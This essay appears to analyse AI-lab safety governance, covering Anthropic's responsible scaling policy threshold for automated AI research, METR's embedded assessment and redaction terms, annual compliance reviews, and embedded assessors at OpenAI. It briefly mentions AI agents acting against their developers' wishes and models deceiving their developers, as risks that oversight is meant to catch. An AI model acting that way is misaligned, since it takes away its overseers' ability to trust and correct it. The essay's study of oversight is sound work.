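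The policy also does not generally require Anthropic to pause at the threshold. Anthropic promises to delay development when it has a clear lead, or when it lags behind competitors that have all made strong safety cases, but is otherwise free to continue. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The timing is consistent with a response to the threshold, but also with the concerns about misuse and unauthorised actions that Amodei gave as reasons.

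When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4 as current, so it had not changed the threshold or the accompanying rules since deciding it had met them.

### The missing decision-maker

The policy does not clearly assign this decision to anyone. Under the policy, the threshold is met if "we determine" that it is. The chief executive and the RSO judge whether a Risk Report is adequate, and the RSO interprets the policy, but Anthropic made the November determination outside a Risk Report. The RSO could have made it alone as a matter of interpretation or together with the chief executive, or the board could have made it while approving the share sale.

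The board must have had a reason to read the paragraph, because American law requires the chief executive and a majority of the directors to sign a registration statement, and they can be liable for serious errors in it. But directors can sign because their lawyers and managers assure them the statement is accurate, so their signatures would not show that they had weighed the evidence themselves.

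The trustees' role is even less clear. Anthropic promises to brief them regularly on its models' capabilities and risks, so they may have known about the acceleration before investors did, and may have pressed the company to announce it. Nothing published so far shows whether either happened.

Anthropic's public statements are consistent with at least two accounts of the change, and knowing who decided would help outsiders interpret it. If the RSO had wanted to declare the threshold met in August and Amodei had disagreed, the November filing would suggest that the RSO's view eventually prevailed. If both had agreed in August that it had not been met and changed their minds when new forecasts arrived, the procedure would appear to have worked better.

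### What METR could see, and what it could publish

METR's staff had far better access to Anthropic than an ordinary outside reviewer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, together doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

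They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. When they included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

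METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. This matters for the second condition in Anthropic's definition, which requires only that a large contribution from automated research be plausible. Outsiders can do little to test the guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

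The reason is credible, because if METR had explained exactly which research tasks AI speeds up, and by how much, a competitor could have copied the most successful methods. That could make everyone's progress faster and more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

As a partial remedy, METR negotiated permission to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that material is missing and roughly what it covers. The terms were different for METR's other recent work on Anthropic.

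| METR's publication | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the Risk Report's misalignment section, 20 October | The internal Risk Report only | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
| Review of its section on automated research, 5 November | The private report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | METR describes all redactions important to its conclusions |
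| Assessment of acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | The model, and some company information | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |

The review with the least access also had the most restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked publication entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect future work to have different terms. Under the RSP, reviewers conducting a full external review have more freedom. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish whatever they like, including criticism of Anthropic's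 conduct.

Redactions need not be this extensive. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is probably more sensitive than the control of its AI agents, though, since competitors can profit from knowing how fast that research is moving.

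The RSP does not provide for anyone to settle disputes over redactions. A full external review must cover whether the redactions are reasonable, so a reviewer who disagrees can object in public. That puts some pressure on Anthropic, but readers have to decide between the two sides without seeing the disputed passage. The trust would be well suited to settle these disputes, because it already approves the choice of reviewers and can itself declare a report significantly redacted.

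### An annual check on procedure

Anthropic has promised that a third party will review, about once a year, whether the company has followed its own procedures. This is the outside check most relevant to its governance bodies.

The promise was already in the version of the policy that took effect in May 2025, so at least one review should have taken place by December 2026. Neither the current policy nor its changelog mentions a completed review. Anthropic also doesn't promise to publish the findings, so it could keep this promise without outsiders learning anything. By contrast, it asks the external reviewers of its Risk Reports for a public report.

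For the August Risk Report, a compliance reviewer could ask for the approval record and check whether both Amodei and the RSO had given their approval. She could also check that the board and the trust promptly received the report and the internal feedback, and that at least 200 employees saw the full text. She could do all this without knowing whether 1.97 was the right estimate, and her answers wouldn't help a competitor build a better model.

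She would find the November determination harder to assess. The policy has no procedure for deciding, outside a Risk Report, that Anthropic has met a threshold, so the company could hardly have broken one. At best, she could record who made the decision and recommend a rule for next time.

A case in the August report shows the limits of a purely procedural check. According to The Next Web, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the problem itself. An annual reviewer might have found it sooner by asking where the filters were switched on. But Anthropic could reasonably have said that this question was about whether its safeguards worked, which the review does not cover.

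### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors, who work inside a company for weeks or months, may be better placed to learn how it makes decisions. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had committed to giving them "employee-like access" and had begun working with some. He also wants legislation to require embedded assessors. In September, Sam Altman promised employee-level access at OpenAI, and on 16 November the company announced a first phase with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

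Employee-level access is limited, because most employees can't see everything. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all its regular-clearance staff and instead promised to share them with at least 200 people. An assessor with an ordinary employee's access might therefore see less than METR did in the autumn.

OpenAI's governance bodies are harder still to study. OpenAI promises its employees only a summary of a recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so an assessor with the same rights as employees might never see the original advice on a model like Astra. The minutes of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could be even more difficult to obtain, because the committee belongs to the nonprofit and an agreement with the company might not cover its records.

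OpenAI could give the four organisations more access than an employee gets, but it is not known to have offered them either body's records. Their specialities suggest that they will spend most of their time on the models. That is sensible if the main worry is that a model will deceive its developers, but it would do little to show whether executives listen when someone reports the deception.

Suppose an assessor asks for the SAG's recommendation on Astra and a manager refuses. The assessor could complain to an executive, but that executive may be the one who overruled the SAG. The SSC would be more independent, but no known public rule gives it the role of hearing such disputes, and it would have a conflict of interest if the assessor wanted the SSC's own minutes.

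Assessors also need employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's main technical contact there. Whatever the reason, a colleague who remembers the dispute may hesitate to tell an assessor that an executive ignored the SAG. Written rules about what staff may share would protect both employees and the company.

### What the ratings measure

Outsiders can learn little about particular bodies from independent ratings. The low scores Stelling and colleagues gave for risk governance, and the Future of Life Institute's finding that some frameworks do not mention audit, show how much the companies leave out. But raters who read a framework can give Anthropic credit for having the chief executive and the RSO approve each Risk Report, even if they don't know whether either has ever refused.

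The Future of Life Institute's overall rankings are even less informative here, because a company could improve its rank by publishing better safety research even if its review committee had stopped meeting.

A rating of these bodies would have to be based on decisions. A rater could pick ten releases from each company and ask who approved each one, when, after what advice and over whose objections. At present, nearly every answer would be "unknown".

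### Cheap disclosures

Three kinds of information would greatly improve what outsiders know, and a company could gather all of them in a few days.

The simplest disclosure would be a list of members. OpenAI could name the people on the SAG, Google could name those on its Launch Review forum, and Anthropic could confirm who its RSO is. Outsiders could then see whether the people reviewing a model also run the team that built it. OpenAI already listed the SSC's members in 2024, and Google DeepMind named the leaders of two of its councils in 2025.

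Named members might face harassment or become targets for spies, and Anthropic lists employees' privacy among its reasons for redacting Risk Reports. These concerns could justify leaving out junior staff, but they are a weak reason to leave out senior executives whose names and jobs are already on the company's website.

Next, a company could publish how often its safety body recommended against something and how often leadership went ahead anyway. OpenAI already promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, so it would only have to count the decisions. Publishing an annual total would not reveal anything about a model's design. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified in open court that his committee formally requested two delays, and there is no sign that his testimony damaged the company.

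The best argument against a public count is that it could change the advice. SAG members might avoid making a formal objection if they knew it would be counted, or executives might press them to call it a suggestion. A low count would also be hard to interpret. OpenAI could reduce both problems by also reporting how many releases it changed after the SAG raised a concern.

Dated decisions would be the most valuable of the three. For the automated research threshold, Anthropic could publish two sentences saying who decided that it had met the threshold, on what day, and whether the RSO, the board and the trust agreed. It could then answer the main question that METR's eleven weeks at the company left unanswered for the public, without publishing any forecasts.

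Companies mostly justify secrecy by citing trade secrets, public safety and legal obligations. Those reasons apply much more to the evidence behind a decision than to its date or the name of the person who made it. Legal risk is the more likely obstacle to publishing those two details, since a signed decision would give plaintiffs and regulators someone to question if the model later caused harm. Executives will understandably dislike that, but answering for the decision is a large part of an accountable officer's job.

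Openness can also win a company some credit. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports. He found some of what Anthropic revealed in August alarming, but thought slightly better of the company for volunteering it.
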